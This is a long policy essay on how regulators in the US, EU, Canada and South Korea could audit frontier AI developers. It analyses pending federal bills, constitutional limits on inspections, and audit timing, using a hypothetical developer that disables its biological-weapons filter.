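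The FRONTIER Act would make the developer keep the yearly report, but it has no similar rule for the yearly auditor's notes, and the developer might forbid her to take any. If Ostrel let its auditor read the filter's change log only in a room where notes were forbidden, she would have to write down the date of the spring entry from memory afterwards. If Ostrel's lawyers then said she had confused two customers, she would have nothing to show them, though she could look again if the entry was still there. American rules for financial audits require the auditor to keep working papers for seven years, largely so that an inspector can later check what the auditor did.

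An IVO would have more protection than the yearly auditor. Any conditions that a developer set for it would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". The IVO would have to describe any material limit in its report, so that readers could see what it had missed, and keep its supporting material for at least five years. It's hard to see why the yearly auditor should have less protection, and the stricter wording could go into both clauses without revealing any more secrets.

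### The clause that gives the regulator the choice

An IVO would mostly set its own reporting schedule, based on how severe the risks were and how fast they were changing. If it concluded that new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, it would have to send a supplemental report within seven days. People already inside the company would therefore decide most of the timing, and they are quite likely to notice a change before government officials do.

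The Under Secretary could also require a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment, or an IVO to submit a report, "at any time". Such an order could be issued only to reproduce or validate earlier findings, to check whether the developer had made the recommended corrections, or to monitor a significant change in risk, for example after a serious incident. The Under Secretary would decide whether the order was necessary.

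This audit is fully discretionary, and in one respect the power is wider than the Commission's, because the Under Secretary would not have to consult a board or wait for documents first. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and would normally send a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, so the Under Secretary would often have information to act on. An order could also cover a model that the company used only internally, whereas the Commission may have no power over such a model.

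In other respects the power is narrower. It applies only to the largest developers, so nobody could order an extra audit of a company with $4 billion in revenue. The Under Secretary's staff could read the IVO's unredacted report and supporting papers, but the bill has no counterpart to Article 92, which lets officials test the model themselves. The bill also doesn't require a different IVO when the purpose is to validate earlier findings. Unless the Under Secretary's rules or the order itself dealt with this, an IVO could be checking for its own mistakes. This weakness would exist even if every IVO were scrupulous and independent of the developers who pay it.

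The regulator could also shape the assessments through licensing, without ordering any itself. An applicant would have to submit a plan setting out its tests, its methods and how it would keep them up to date, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part adequate. Licensing would also determine when the assessments began, because the duty to hire an IVO would start a year after the first IVO with spare capacity got its licence. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so the earliest assessments would probably come about eighteen months after enactment, or not at all if no applicant qualified.

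### What would have happened to the state audits

The July bill came out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That draft was partly meant to replace state rules with federal ones, and the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override three state laws on frontier developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

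The U.S. House of Representatives version from July bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" for developers on third-party auditing. "New" could mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, or obligations that a state imposes after the federal law passes. Illinois had signed its audit law seventeen days before the House version, so its audits might have survived under the second reading.

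The difference would have been modest for the larger companies. If Congress had passed the bill at the end of 2026, the first federal audits would have been due at the end of 2027, just before those in Illinois. States would have lost more in the long run, because they couldn't have written a stricter access clause once the weaknesses of the federal one became clear.

### The bills of December 2026

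None of the three current federal proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. As recently as September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have overridden them. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft also included a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block models.

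Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It keeps the IVOs and adds no binding federal safety standards, so private assessors would again make many of the judgements about what is safe enough. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version with Trahan, hasn't formally joined the new one, although she has said they are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, whose announcement Targeted News Service carried on 3 December, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The developer's application would trigger the examination, so the developer would control its timing, and the regulator's choice would come at the end, when it approved or refused the release. This would give the regulator leverage, because a developer with a finished model and impatient customers has a strong reason to hand over what the examiners ask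 for. That leverage would weaken after approval, and the requirement would not cover a model that stays inside the company. The examiners would be IVOs here too, so the regulator would base its decision on tests run by others.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Targeted News Service reported that the bill's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. According to Hashim and colleagues, the evaluators would test models against the government's safety standards before a company released them or used them internally.

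With evaluators permanently on site, a regulator would not need to find a trigger or wait for an annual audit date. An evaluator on site might have heard in April that the filter was off. The regulator would still have to decide, mainly, where to send evaluators and what they should examine first, and it would need many of them. The Commission's AI Office would struggle to run such a system because it is short of staff even for a handful of evaluations.

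The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. As Hashim and colleagues read it, CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. An evaluator would then have to check how the company makes its models as well as what they can do, and tests of a finished model would be little help in checking how it was made.

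Rep. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, describes the bill's purpose more modestly in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying that it brings in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. Co-sponsor Rep. Don Beyer says in the same statement that they are still seeking advice on the text, so the details may well change.

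| Bill | What the regulator would decide | What it would leave to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Which IVOs get licences; whether to order an extra assessment of the largest developers | Regular timing, to the statute and the IVO; the examination, to the auditor or IVO |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | The rules for evaluations; whether to block a dangerous model | The examination, to IVOs |
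| MONITOR Act | Whether a model may be released | The date of the application, to the developer; the examination, to IVOs |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The safety standards, the work of its own evaluators, and whether to block a release | Much less than the others |

SAFE is probably the strongest of these bills on access and the slowest to take effect. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in spring 2027, which would be fast, the evaluators would start work in autumn 2028, after the first Illinois audits had begun. None of these bills is close to passing, and whichever advances first will have to survive constitutional objections from the companies it covers.

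In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. No federal statute requires approval for a release, so the comparison with current law makes sense only if the government already has some means of stopping one.

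### Is federal pre-release review voluntary?

Federal testing before release began voluntarily in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the body that is now CAISI examine their models before and after release. By June 2026 an executive order had set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. CAISI did this kind of work without a statute of its own. The draft Great American AI Act would have established CAISI in law, under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper.

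A developer is therefore formally free to decline, but in practice this seems not to be the case. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, companies already treat the government's agreement as necessary.

This is a brief remark by well-informed journalists, who don't identify any legal power. It's plausible, though, because the federal government buys AI systems, licenses exports of advanced chips and can make it easier or harder to build data centres. A company that released a model over an official objection would risk more than bad publicity. It's hard to say what it would lose, because the framework for these reviews isn't public and no statute sets a penalty.

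Informal pressure of this kind can produce deep access quickly, or it can produce very little, and outsiders would have trouble telling which had happened. An official who wants to see a company's logs has no clause to cite, so whether the company agrees depends on how it sees its relations with the White House at the time. The official also has no duty to give reasons or to treat two companies alike. A developer that thinks it has been singled out has no obvious decision to appeal.

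The July FRONTIER Act would have restricted this practice. Its emergency procedure would have been the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and developers could have challenged any other attempt in court. Informal reviews on different grounds, such as ordinary military security, could have continued. The bill would have given the government a clear power to stop a model, with written findings and a hearing, while limiting its ability to pressure companies privately. Whether that would have made anyone safer depends mostly on how well private pressure works, and the people who know aren't in a position to publish what they know.

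### The accord and its auditors

On 16 September 2026, a group of organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate to ask for binding rules. The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), which published the letter. They welcomed the companies' recent promises of transparency but pointed out that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits. Thirteen days later, the White House accord promised independent audits but didn't make them mandatory.

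The companies and the White House settled the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors only on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues write that the SI Force, the White House's task force on superintelligence, set it. If so, the government has some influence over the timing of these audits, even though it has no legal power to order them. So far it has used that influence only to set the hiring deadline.

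A company can meet a deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract. That contract will settle most of what the FRONTIER Act spells out, including which records the auditor may read, whether she may copy them and whom she may interview. If Ostrel were a signatory and refused to show its auditor the change log, she could complain to Ostrel, resign, or perhaps tell the White House if her confidentiality terms allowed it. The accord isn't a law, so she couldn't go to court under it.

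Still, an on-site auditor could question the engineers about the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Commission has so far pursued only by letter.

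## Legal limits on forcing a developer to open its systems

The auditors in the White House accord will have access because the companies have agreed to it. A company that agrees gives up most of its legal objections, so these limits matter mainly when a company refuses. Suppose Congress has passed a law that lets an official audit any frontier developer whenever she thinks it necessary. She tells Ostrel that she wants to read the filter's change log and test the model that same afternoon. Ostrel's lawyers refuse, and she goes to court.

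A court reviewing a compulsory audit would first consider whether Congress gave the regulator the power to order it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect that agencies will need new legislation before they can restrict AI models. One reason is the major questions doctrine, under which courts won't read a power of great economic or political importance into a vague statute. The paper discusses licensing AI models and classifying research, but a compulsory audit without a clear statute would face the same objection.

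Even if the statute is clear, Ostrel's lawyers can argue that the audit is an unreasonable search, that it takes the company's property, or that it forces the company to speak. If the official sent a private firm, they can add that Congress cannot give government power to one. The search argument is the most developed, although the judge would have to rely mostly on cases about warehouses, mines and junkyards.

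### Inspection cases from 1967 to 2015

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and a search without a judge's warrant is usually unreasonable. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), San Francisco prosecuted a tenant who had refused to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the tenant because he had no way of knowing whether the inspection was necessary or how far the inspector could go, and could challenge it only by refusing and risking a conviction. But the Court also made these warrants easy to get. The city didn't have to suspect his home in particular, as long as it had reasonable standards for deciding which areas to inspect.

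The U.S. Supreme Court's *See v. Seattle* (1967), issued on the same day, applied the rule to businesses. The owner of a locked warehouse had refused to let a fire inspector in for a routine inspection. Justice Clark, who dissented in both cases, expected that the new warrants would be a formality, which officials would print in pads of a thousand, and that many people would refuse inspections. In Portland, Oregon, where householders could decline an inspection, about one in six did.

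The U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) is the most important of these cases for a discretionary audit. A federal workplace-safety inspector had asked to see the back rooms of a plumbing and electrical business. Nobody had complained about the business; it had come up in the agency's selection process. The Court held that the owner could insist on a warrant, because the statute gave officials "almost unbridled discretion" over when and whom to search. The agency could get the warrant by showing that a neutral plan had selected the business, and it didn't have to warn the owner first.

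In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court added mining to the closely regulated industries, already including liquor and firearms, that it had excused from the usual warrant requirement. The president of a quarry company had stopped an inspector who was checking whether the company had corrected 25 earlier violations. The Court sided with the inspector, largely because the mining statute was specific. It required at least four inspections a year for underground mines and two for surface mines, a return visit after a violation, and an immediate inspection if a miner reported a dangerous condition. Inspectors could not force their way in. If an owner refused entry, the government had to go to court, where the owner could ask the judge to protect trade secrets.

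In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), five plain-clothes police officers had walked into a Brooklyn junkyard, learned that the owner had no licence and no record of his stock, and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search and set out a test for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

1. The government must have a substantial interest in the rules that the inspection enforces.
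2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make those rules work.
3. The statute must be an adequate substitute for a warrant, "in terms of the certainty and regularity of its application". It has to tell the owner that inspections will happen and what they cover, and it has to limit the inspectors' discretion.

The Court applied the third part leniently. The statute set no maximum number of inspections, and the trial record didn't explain why the officers had chosen that junkyard on that day. Justice Brennan argued in dissent that if junkyards were closely regulated, few businesses in New York would fall outside that category.

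The U.S. Supreme Court was stricter in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck down the rule because owners could not take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. It had only ever treated four industries as closely regulated (liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards), and it declined to add hotels because nothing about running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Even if hotels had qualified, the rule would have failed the *Burger* test, partly because it gave the police too much discretion over which hotels to search and in what circumstances.

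In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, Little noted that the vote was five to four and read the decision as narrowing the exception for closely regulated industries. Lower courts haven't always read it that way. In its *Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce accuses a district court of taking an "improperly broad" approach to the exception.

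### How an AI audit would fare

The official who wants Ostrel's log that afternoon has no warrant, so she needs the exception for closely regulated industries. She would first have to show that frontier AI development is closely regulated, which would be difficult in December 2026. Most of the American rules in force require only disclosure and lack a clear way to check compliance, as the law firm Akerman noted of California's and New York's. She also couldn't use the audit power itself as proof of close regulation. Brennan, in the minority, called that "obvious bootstrapping", and his objection is hard to answer.

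The best argument for allowing warrantless inspections of frontier AI developers comes from *Dewey*. The quarry company argued that quarries had no long history of regulation, and the U.S. Supreme Court answered that it would be absurd if new industries with enormous potential dangers, such as nuclear power, could never face warrantless inspections. Frontier AI fits that description much better than hotels do. If Congress passed thorough safety rules along with the audit power, a court might well treat the industry as closely regulated from the start. A statute that created the audit power and little else probably wouldn't be enough.

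The first part of the *Burger* test is then easy, since nobody disputes that preventing mass deaths is a substantial interest.

The second part is a closer question. Ostrel could switch its filter back on in seconds, and if it keeps poor records, an engineer could edit the change log within hours. These risks seem to favor a surprise inspection, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from Los Angeles, which said hotels would falsify their registers if they had time to object. An officer could get a warrant without telling the hotel, or guard the register until a judge had heard the objection. For Ostrel, the equivalent of guarding the register would be an order to preserve the log and lodge a sealed copy with the court. That works for records but is less useful for testing the filter as it is running at that moment. For that test, the official would need a warrant obtained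 without telling Ostrel.

The law would most likely fail on the third part, because it lets the regulator choose whom to audit and when. The rules and proposals already described differ a lot in how much of that choice they allow.

| Rule | Who faces an audit, and when | Prospects on the third part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Every covered developer, every year | Good |
| Extra assessments under the July FRONTIER Act | The largest developers, at any time, for one of the purposes listed in the bill | Uncertain |
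| An American copy of the Commission's power to evaluate systemic risks | Any developer of a systemic-risk model, when the regulator chooses | Poor |

The extra assessments have a reasonable chance of being upheld because their purposes resemble those of the mining statute, which also provided for return visits and for inspections after a report of danger. In a footnote to *Burger*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a statute could leave the number of inspections open if the statute as a whole adequately limited the inspectors' discretion. But under the FRONTIER clause, the Under Secretary would decide whether an order was necessary, and a judge might think this left too little for anyone else to check.

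Unlimited discretion would hurt the official's case even if she had an excellent reason for choosing Ostrel. If the statute doesn't require a reason, the judge can't tell whether she acted on a customer's complaint about pathogens or on a grudge against Ostrel's chief executive. Ostrel can't tell either, and it can't predict how often she will come back. In *Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court imagined a hotel that the police had searched ten times a day for three months without finding a violation. Even then, the owner could refuse the next search only at his own risk. Los Angeles had about 2,000 hotels, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator free to choose among them could do great harm to one of them.

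The Fourth Amendment cases conflict less than they seem to with recent arguments for giving regulators more discretion over AI. They leave officials free to decide whom to ask, what to ask about and which risks to worry about. They apply when a company refuses and the official wants to punish it or go in anyway. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* recommends combining strong powers to gather information with discretion to act on it, because regulators of a fast-changing technology need flexibility and a chance to build expertise. The longer article behind it, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, accepts that supervisors sometimes have real power with limited accountability, but finds that they often use it effectively.

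### Warrants, subpoenas and licence conditions

The official has three ways to repair her case, and each puts somebody or something between her judgement and Ostrel's door.

With a warrant, a judge checks her choice of developer before she arrives. She could rely on specific evidence, such as the customer's complaint, or on a written plan that selects developers by neutral criteria. She wouldn't need to show that Ostrel had probably broken the law. A warrant lets her arrive unannounced and suits a search of live systems. Its weakness, which Justice Clark identified, is that a judge who knows nothing about AI may sign whatever the agency's experts submit.

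A regulator can issue a subpoena herself, without suspecting a violation. *See* requires the demand to be limited in scope, relevant in purpose and specific, and the company must be able to challenge it before a judge before facing a penalty. A demand for "all changes to the biological-weapons filter from 1 March to 31 May" would probably pass, while one for "everything concerning safety" would invite a long dispute. In *Patel* the U.S. Supreme Court recommended this route and cited a Justice Department count of about 335 federal subpoena powers, so Congress would have ample precedent. But a subpoena gives the company notice, and it is meant for obtaining records. An order to run the model for a week with its filter off goes well beyond that, so the statute should provide for such orders separately, with the same chance to object.

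The third remedy is a licence condition. *See* left intact the schemes that require an inspection before a company markets a product, and in later cases the Court reasoned that a gun dealer who accepts a federal licence knows that inspectors will come. If Ostrel needed approval to release a model, as it would under the MONITOR Act, Congress could make access to the model a condition of approval. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses a lighter arrangement in which developers would register their frontier models. Registration alone wouldn't show that a model was safe, but its conditions could give every developer advance notice of which inspections to expect, which is much of what the third part of the *Burger* test requires.

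Ostrel's customers may have rights in the data the auditor reads. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that the government may be conducting an unconstitutional search if it compels cloud companies to hand over users' data, particularly when the users have encrypted it. The argument is weaker for a developer whose own systems must read a request to answer it. Even so, the official would be wise to ask for the filter's change log before the conversations that passed through it, because the log is what she needs and it may contain nothing a customer wrote.

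### Trade secrets and the right to keep people out

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its research data to sell its products. For several years, the law had guaranteed that such data would stay confidential. The Court held that the government could owe Monsanto compensation if it broke that guarantee, but owed nothing for data submitted when there was no guarantee or after Congress had openly changed the terms.

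Ostrel would argue that its weights and training methods are worth billions and lose much of their value once outsiders have seen them. The government could reply that an auditor who reads a secret and keeps it confidential has taken very little. The danger comes from disclosure, so the confidentiality rules in an audit law also protect the government from having to pay enormous compensation. Even if Ostrel's claim succeeded, it would usually receive money, and the audit would go ahead.

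Ostrel's other property argument comes from *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had given union organisers the right to enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that this took the owners' right to exclude people, and that the state had to pay for it. The SAFE AI Act would allow evaluators to work permanently inside a company, which looks uncomfortably similar to the access California gave organisers.

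The Court made an exception for ordinary inspections, which its reasoning might otherwise have threatened. The government can require access for reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit, licence or registration, as long as the access is related and roughly proportionate to the risk. An AI audit tied to a release licence should fit this exception. Ostrel could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for a share of the crop. But the Court distinguished raisins, which it called a healthy snack, from the pesticides in *Monsanto*, and a model that might help someone grow a pathogen is more like the pesticides.

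The exception is harder to apply to a model that Ostrel uses only internally, because a company that isn't selling anything may not need a permit. Congress could require one for training or using such a model. Without that requirement, the government would have to defend the evaluators' presence as an ordinary lawful search, or pay compensation. *Cedar Point* was also about people walking onto land, and it is unclear how far it applies to an auditor who logs in remotely.

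### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and AI developers can cite two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The first blocked a state requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. The second, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, came a few weeks later and blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. In both cases the court thought the state was forcing companies to give opinions on controversial subjects.

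An audit is less vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge than a requirement that the developer write its own assessment, because Ostrel would hand over a log that already exists and the auditor would write the opinion. If the law does require Ostrel to publish something, courts are more lenient about factual and uncontroversial statements in a commercial setting, and "the filter was off for six weeks" is a factual statement. A compelled-speech challenge would be stronger against a duty to assess, for example, the model's effect on democratic debate. Lawmakers who want that assessment would be safer asking the auditor for it.

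Ostrel might also claim that the model itself is protected speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, although the law on software remains unsettled. They propose letting the government stop a release, which is more intrusive than an audit, and still expect a licensing scheme with proper procedures to survive a constitutional challenge. Another version of their paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, states that protection for algorithms or outputs "does not foreclose regulation".

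### Public power in private hands

Most American proposals would use private auditors, and some of Ostrel's lawyers would object that only the government may exercise government power. The classic case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later the Court upheld a revised coal law because a public commission now supervised the private boards and made the final decisions.

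Courts still disagree about how much supervision is enough. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that Congress had given a private horse-racing authority too much power to enforce federal rules, including the power to search premises and impose fines. Two other appeals courts had rejected similar challenges. In 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider, after it allowed the Federal Communications Commission to rely on a private company to calculate charges, subject to the agency's approval.

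On this reasoning, an IVO that examines Ostrel and reports to a licensing official is fairly safe from legal challenge, while one whose bad report automatically took the model off the market would be much less so. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a design that would be easier to defend. The government would set the standards, accredit and supervise the verifiers, and direct them when it wanted a for-cause examination (one prompted by a specific concern). The verifiers would also contribute to the next set of standards, which is harmless if officials really decide what goes in, but less so if they lack the expertise to disagree.

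Using private auditors doesn't free the government from the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out with strong government encouragement. If a statute orders a developer to admit an auditor, a court would probably treat the audit as a government search, even if the developer pays for it.

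### Rights of defence in the European Union

The European Commission would face different objections. European law protects business premises against arbitrary or disproportionate intrusion, but it doesn't always require a judge's permission in advance. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could inspect a company's offices on its own decision, because the company could get a full review in court afterwards. Choosing freely when to audit is therefore less of a legal problem for the Commission than for a US regulator. The AI Act doesn't give the Commission power to enter Ostrel's offices, but a court would probably apply similar principles to a demand for remote access, which can reveal more than a visit.

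Deutsche Bahn won the case on another point. The Commission had sent inspectors to look for evidence about discounts on electricity for trains. Before the inspection, officials told them about a separate complaint concerning a subsidiary, which the inspection decision didn't mention. The inspectors found documents about the subsidiary, and the Commission used them to justify further inspections. The Court annulled the decisions ordering those further inspections, because a company must know the subject of an inspection to cooperate and defend itself.

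Suppose the Commission requests access to Ostrel's model to study biological risks, but privately tells its experts to look for pirated books in the training data. Ostrel could challenge any findings about the books. If the experts came across the books by accident, the Commission could open a second investigation. An access decision with a broad purpose lets the experts examine more, but a court might find it too vague. The Commission therefore has to decide what it wants before it asks, which is a mild and probably healthy restriction.

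*Orkem v Commission* (1989) limits the questions that the Commission can put to a company. The Commission had asked a French chemicals firm about suspected price-fixing meetings between producers. The Court of Justice held that a company must supply facts and existing documents, even incriminating ones, but need not give answers that amount to admitting the infringement. Ostrel would therefore have to say on which dates the filter was off, but could refuse to explain why it had decided to breach its legal duties. The results of the experts' own tests aren't answers from Ostrel, so an evaluation can establish things that the Commission couldn't make the company admit. American companies have even less protection at home, where a corporation has no right against self-incrimination, although its employees do.

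The limits on what happens to Ostrel's secrets are more detailed. EU officials owe a duty of professional secrecy under the EU treaties, and the European Commission's implementing regulation extends it to outside experts. If Ostrel fails to identify its business secrets when asked, the Commission may assume there are none. It may also decide that an overriding interest requires disclosing a secret. Ostrel then has a week to object. If the Commission insists, it must give reasons and wait at least another week before disclosing the secret, which leaves Ostrel little time to go to court.

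Ostrel can't see the Commission's file, or learn what the experts have found, until it receives preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. Even then, only its named outside advisers can normally read the unredacted documents, which may include a competitor's secrets. Its written defence is limited to 50 pages, not counting annexes. In competition cases the Commission can also read a company's correspondence with its in-house lawyers and with outside lawyers who aren't qualified in Europe. If the same rule applies here, Ostrel should be careful about what it writes to its law firm in San Francisco.

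### A regulator in Brussels and a developer in California

Ostrel's servers, engineers and change log are in California, where the Commission has no authority to conduct searches. The AI Act still applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A foreign provider must normally appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the technical documentation and deals with the AI Office. The representative can receive a demand for access but can't meet it unless someone in California grants the permissions.

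If Ostrel refused, the Commission could fine it. According to Christoph, fines for providers can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. American courts generally don't enforce foreign governments' penalties, so to collect a fine the Commission would depend on whatever money and property Ostrel had in Europe.

The threat of losing market access puts more pressure on a developer than a fine does. Suppose Ostrel's worldwide turnover is €10 billion a year, of which €2 billion comes from the EU. A fine of 3 percent would cost it €300 million once, while losing the EU market would cost it €2 billion in sales every year. The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and its July regulation lets it bar one temporarily before opening formal proceedings. A temporary bar requires some initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, so the Commission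 couldn't use this power against Ostrel merely for being slow to hand over a password.

The threat of a European ban has weaknesses that no drafting can remove. European hospitals and companies would also lose the products they have built on Ostrel's model, and they would complain to the Commission. A developer that earns little in Europe, or values its secrets more than its European sales, can leave. A ban does nothing about a model that Ostrel never offered in Europe, although an accident with that model could still harm Europeans.

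The American government could also block access. In January 2025 it announced export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It abandoned them that May, but a later administration could bring them back. Ostrel would then have one government demanding access and another forbidding it. Keeping the weights on Ostrel's own machines might not help, because American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States.

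## When to audit: fixed dates, triggers, chance and the regulator's judgement

American courts dislike laws that let a regulator choose whom to inspect and when. If a fixed calendar worked just as well, lawmakers could avoid this objection by writing one into the statute. Economists have studied the timing of inspections for decades, mostly among polluters, and have used an experiment in India to estimate how much a regulator's judgement adds.

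### Five ways to start an audit

An audit can start on a set date, after an event, on suspicion of a breach, by random selection, or whenever the regulator sees fit. Many laws combine several of these, and a developer with something to hide would exploit each one differently.

| What starts the audit | Example | What a dishonest developer could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A date | Illinois's yearly audit | Tidy up beforehand |
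| An event | An application to release a model under the MONITOR Act | Call a new model an update, or keep quiet about an incident |
| Suspicion | Section 15 of Canada's AI and Data Act | Keep the evidence inside the company |
| A random draw | Extra factory inspections in Gujarat, India | Gamble on not coming up |
| Free judgement | China's rules on generative AI | Cultivate the officials who decide |

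If audits happen on fixed dates, no official has to decide whether to hold one, so nobody can lobby her against it. But findings go out of date between audits. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, discuss audits that a developer's own auditors carry out for its board, but a regulator has the same problem. They expect findings about who has authority to stop a release to stay true for a long time, findings about logs and access controls to stay true for less time, and findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date soonest, because people keep discovering new ways around its refusals. They put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so a developer might release three models between yearly audits.

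Threats also change quickly. Gomez and colleagues recount that Anthropic reported in August 2025 that people were closely directing the cyberattacks that misused its model, and in November described a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. An autumn audit planned in August would have been designed for attacks closely directed by people.

Scheduling audits more often helps only up to a point. Quarterly audits are rare even in dangerous industries, because each one takes weeks of preparation and interviews and often takes people away from safety work. Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident, to check that a repair has lasted. They suggest responding to unexpected events with a quick review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance.

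Events that could trigger an audit include a safety incident, an unexpected jump in capability, or a release without the required sign-off. The law has to define these events. Canada's government tried to stop developers from passing off new models as updates by treating a changed system as a new one if the change could create different risks or make the safeguards less effective. Incidents are harder to use as triggers, because the company usually knows about them first. If reporting an incident triggers an audit, managers have a reason to decide that it wasn't serious enough to report. The penalty for hiding an incident therefore has to be clearly worse for the company than the audit.

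Choosing companies by lottery keeps grudges and lobbying out of the decision, but it also sends auditors to many companies that have done nothing wrong. Random selection may be more useful within an audit, for choosing what to examine. Suppose Ostrel's auditor has time to read four weeks of last year's records closely. If she picks the weeks at random, she has about a 40 percent chance of hitting at least one of the six in which the filter was off. If she has time for eight or nine weeks, she should read every sixth week from a random starting point, which is certain to catch a gap of that length. Ostrel can't prepare for either method, because it doesn't know which weeks she will read.

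### Suspicion in Canada and South Korea

The Canadian government introduced the AI and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The Act is still a good example of an audit power based on suspicion, partly because the government rewrote it while Parliament was considering it.

Under section 15 as the government first tabled it, the minister could order an audit if he had "reasonable grounds to believe" that a company had broken the Act's main duties or an order to produce records. Canadian courts read that phrase as requiring more than suspicion but less than proof on the balance of probabilities. According to the Library of Parliament, the company would have paid for the audit and given the minister the report, and he could then have ordered it to fix the problems described. But the minister could have the audit done only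 by the suspected company itself or by an independent auditor that the company engaged.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), the department in charge of the bill, proposed a much stronger version. A new AI and Data Commissioner would have taken over the audit power and could have used it when a breach was only likely. The Commissioner could also have entered business premises, copied data and tested the system directly. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), in which the law firm Deeth Williams Wall set out the new wording, shows that entry included logging in remotely, but only with the knowledge of the person in charge. The company would no longer have paid for an audit if the Commissioner carried it out.

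The amendments also dealt with political pressure. When the minister asked for an audit, the Commissioner had to carry it out if she had reasonable grounds, and otherwise refuse and give written reasons. Critics had complained that the same department would both promote the AI industry and regulate it. The clause only partly addressed this concern, because the Commissioner would still have worked inside that department, but there would at least have been a written record if a minister tried to use an audit to harass a company.

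In the Ostrel case, only the customer's employee who remembered the dangerous answers could have given the Commissioner grounds for an audit. Even with a lower standard of proof, a suspicion trigger can't work if no evidence reaches the regulator.

South Korea has set a lower standard, and its law is in force. Article 40 of the AI Basic Act lets the Ministry of Science and ICT investigate a suspected breach of the duties on labelling AI content, on the safety of the largest systems, and on "high-impact" uses such as health care. A complaint is also enough, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that officials can visit a company, examine its records and demand data. If they confirm a breach, they can order the company to stop.

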